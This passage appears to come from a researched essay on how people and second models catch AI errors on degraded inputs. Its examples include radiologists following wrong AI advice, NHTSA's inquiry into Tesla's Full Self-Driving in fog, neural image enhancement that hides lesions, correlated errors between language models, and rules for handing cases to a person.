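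*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found that correct AI feedback raised the accuracy of people reading radiographs by 13.4 points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. A net gain like this doesn't show that people catch errors, because they can improve just by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are (*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2023).

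### Noticing an error and giving way anyway

People can read an image correctly and still act on the model's wrong answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents rated breast images and chose each patient's next step. When they saw a wrong risk estimate, they changed their plan to follow it in 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly.

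Responsibility may explain some of this. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding from the software for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Another said referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. *w* therefore depends on the hospital's rules as well as the radiologist's confidence.

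A person who agrees with a model can also become more confident without rechecking the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents sometimes changed their confidence but not their rating after seeing an AI's output, mainly, they said, because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. If both had misread a blurred image in the same way, the resident would become more confident in a wrong answer.

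No published experiment appears to have given clinicians wrong advice on the same scans at several levels of degradation. The closest evidence comes from *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which radiographers rated the quality of each image. They trusted the AI slightly less on images they considered poor (correlation of about 0.26). But image quality had no measurable relation to how often they changed their answer after seeing the AI's, so they may have doubted the AI on poor images without acting on it.

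People probably rely on advice more when they can see less. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review, describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved results overall but led readers to make errors on hard cases. The review also reports that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest radiographs even after being told that the system was unreliable, so a general warning about poor images might have little effect.

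### When a reliable system becomes unreliable

A driver or radiologist often learns to trust a system in good conditions and then has to supervise it in bad ones. One experiment that Liu reanalysed imitates this change, though with chess. The AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time for the first 20 positions and 20% of the time for the last ten, and nobody told the players about the drop.

Players' final moves were good 69.6% of the time in the ten positions before the change. That fell to 20.8% in the five positions after it, close to the AI's own accuracy, then rose to 32.8% in the last five. The moves players chose before seeing any advice stayed about as good, so they still had the skill but had stopped using it.

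After several poor suggestions, the players found out that something had changed. A driver entering a fog bank may not get that many chances, because the first bad decision can cause a crash. But the driver can see the fog, whereas the players had no warning on the chessboard.

### Drivers who supervise a car in poor visibility

A radiologist can compare two written answers, but a driver who supervises an automated car usually learns of a disagreement only when the car fails to brake. At 85 km/h, a car travels 24 metres for every second the driver waits. Stopping from that speed takes about 75 metres, so an alert has to come at least 3.2 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle.

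Drivers may also lose some of their protection in fog when they supervise a system instead of driving. In the fog simulator, drivers slowed down without meaning to, which they can't do if the system controls the speed.

The best evidence about real drivers comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system. The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes and now covers nine. In March 2026 the agency moved it to an engineering analysis. That step usually precedes a recall, and the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA (2026) wrote in the opening document that it would assess the system's ability to detect degraded visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

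In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 more requests, with answers due by August 12. As of early December 2026, the agency had not announced a recall or the end of the case.

Several of NHTSA's requests concern what the driver could have known. A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any tests of how the change affected drivers. A driver watching the road can easily miss a silent yellow message. The agency also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise.

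The letter also lists public statements that might lead drivers to expect too much. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post saying the system struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when the view gets worse.

Tesla has updated the system that detects degraded visibility. It began work on the update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to NHTSA (2026), Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

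Nine crashes can't show how often drivers fail to step in, because nobody counts how often they take over in time. NHTSA also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

### When a poor image looks good

When an image is visibly bad, the person checking it at least knows to be careful. Image enhancement can remove that warning by making the image look better without restoring the information it lost. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration but wrote in their own name, explain this problem in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*.

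An MRI scanner can work faster by collecting fewer measurements and leaving software to fill in the rest. Conventional methods leave visible faults in the image when data are missing. A neural network fills the gaps with whatever is probable given its training images. It can produce a convincing brain, but it has no information about the patient beyond what the scanner collected. Small lesions are unusual, so if the measurements don't show one, the network tends to produce healthy tissue in its place.

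In Delfino and colleagues' example, researchers added a simulated lesion to a brain scan. The conventional method and the network both showed the lesion when the scan was four times faster than normal, and both lost it at eight times. At that speed, the conventional image was so poor that a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, but the network's image looked good enough for a diagnosis.

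A numerical quality check would have led to the same mistake. The network's image, which lacked the lesion, had a smaller average pixel error than the conventional four-times image, where the lesion was still visible. The lesion covers few pixels, so losing it hardly affects the average.

The FDA staff describe a liver CT study in which Jensen and colleagues found the same pattern with real patients. Three readers compared standard scans with low-dose scans that a network had enhanced.

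| Measure | Standard dose | Low dose, enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' rating of image quality, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio in the lesions | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Cancerous lesions found | 159 of 161 (98.8%) | 136 of 161 (84.5%) |

The enhanced images scored better on both measures of image quality, but readers missed 25 lesions on them, compared with two on the higher-dose images. The study changed the dose and the processing together, so the lower dose may have caused most of the loss in detection. Even if it did, the processing kept the people who rated the images from noticing that loss.

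Enhancement can also add false details to an image. Delfino and colleagues cite a 30-year-old man whose network-reconstructed hip scan showed cartilage damage that did not exist.

This is worse for a checker than ordinary blur. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, enhancement would move some of the 100 poor-looking scans into the group that nobody checks. If the diagnostic model and the radiologist both receive the enhanced image, they will also miss the same lesion, so their errors will overlap more. Labeling the image as software-enhanced and giving the radiologist access to the original would restore some of the warning. FDA clearance doesn't replace these measures, because manufacturers often get imaging software cleared for general use without testing it on each diagnosis.

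### Sending poor images to a person

Where clinicians cope better than networks with poor images, hospitals could measure the quality of each image and send the worst ones to a clinician. *Prostate MRI quality improvement* (2026), a set of recommendations from a European working group, states that AI models for detecting cancer often depend more on image quality than human readers do. It adds that nobody has yet shown in clinical use that automatic quality scores improve scans or reports.

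In the mammogram study, slight blur affected radiologists more than networks on microcalcifications but less on soft tissue lesions, so a single score may not work. A hospital doesn't know in advance which kind of lesion a mammogram contains, so it would need readings from both a radiologist and a network.

Routing also misses every error on an image that passes the quality check, whether the image is clear, enhanced or damaged in a way that people barely notice. A hospital could estimate how many errors it misses this way by also sending a clinician a random sample of the images that pass. If the model makes many errors in the sample, the quality score is a poor predictor of the model's errors.

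### A second model as the checker

A second model costs less than a second radiologist and can check every image. It helps only when it is right about images that the first model gets wrong, and models tend to make the same errors. The evidence for these shared errors comes mainly from text.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models have more errors in common if they share a developer or architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so better models are not necessarily better at checking one another.

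Asking the same model again adds even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models had to make rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. The number of independent opinions that *k* answers are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

Thirty answers from the same model are worth 1.1 independent answers, and one answer from each of two different models is worth about 1.3.

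Using a different kind of model doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper systems for scoring text. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one of these systems made with high confidence. Passing that system's low-confidence cases to a language model brought only small gains, because its worst errors were not among them.

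None of these experiments used images, and errors on a blurred scan may overlap more or less than errors in forecasting. The closest visual evidence is from Steyvers and colleagues, whose networks were about as similar to each other as people were to each other. Those networks were all convolutional, so the result doesn't cover a specialist network paired with a conversational model.

A specialist network and a general multimodal model may fail differently. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced chest radiographs with pure noise, the specialist mostly reported disease, while the conversational models that used the image never did. Software that compared their answers would have flagged the fault. On difficult road frames, the strongest general model outperformed the specialists in real bad weather but did worse than they did under artificial corruption. These comparisons involve extreme or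 average cases, so a hospital or carmaker would want to measure the two models' error consistency on its own poor images before relying on the second model as a check.

### Another sensor or another scan

A second viewer can only reinterpret the evidence in the image, but a new measurement can supply what is missing. If a patient moved during a mammogram, a repeat may well be sharp, and the radiologist and the model can both read the new image. A repeat means another appointment or another dose of radiation, so the decision to take one should depend on whether the blur could hide what the doctor is looking for.

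Retaking an image doesn't help if whatever degraded it is still there. A cataract will cloud the next retinal photograph too, and a second frame from a camera facing the sun will probably contain the same glare. A different kind of sensor is more useful. Radar, for example, uses radio waves, which pass through fog and are unaffected by sunlight. If a camera and a radar each independently missed 20% of stopped cars in fog, they would both miss the same car only 4% of the time.

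Tesla, by contrast, began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced its system for detecting degraded visibility as part of the change. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has asked for the tests and internal messages behind the document. It has also asked how far each sensor can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would show how much radar would have helped.

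Readings from extra sensors can conflict. If a car with two sensors brakes whenever either one detects an obstacle, it will miss fewer obstacles but also brake for both sensors' false alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla about changes it made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards.

### Rules for handing over

A deferral rule decides which images a model answers itself and which it passes to a person. Ideally, the model would hand over an image when

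*p*_P − *c* > *p*_M,

where *p*_P and *p*_M are the chances that the person and the model are right about that image, and *c* is the cost of the person's time on the same scale. Degraded images make both chances hard to estimate. Models' confidence often stays high as their accuracy falls, and few studies have measured how well clinicians or drivers do at each level of damage.

A simpler rule is to have a person check an image whenever two models disagree. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, with an error consistency of 0.5. They disagree on 16 of every 100 images, so the person checks only those. If the person is right about 80% of them, about 13 of the 16 end up correct, and the overall error rate falls from 20% to about 15%. About four-fifths of the remaining errors are on the 12 images that the person never checks because both models gave the same wrong answer.

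How and when the person sees the AI's output also matters. Kim and colleagues told their radiologists to look at the software's marks before the original scan. Reading the scan first would at least give them an opinion of their own to compare with the software's. Liu cites an experiment by Nair and colleagues (2025) in which people were less easily misled when they had to ask for the AI's advice than when it appeared unprompted.

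There is weaker evidence that explanations and training help people catch an AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of trials, and participants saw up to four versions of the display, some with explanations. They overrode 39% of the wrong advice but also 28% of the right advice, so they were right on 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI. The fuller displays led people to accept more correct advice but did not help them reject more wrong advice. In another experiment that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance, but they did no better when the AI was wrong.

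A hospital can hold back a doubtful reading until a radiologist can check it, but a car in fog can't wait for a driver who hasn't yet seen the problem. If the system slows the car as soon as its view gets worse, before determining whether there is an obstacle, both the driver and the sensors get more time.
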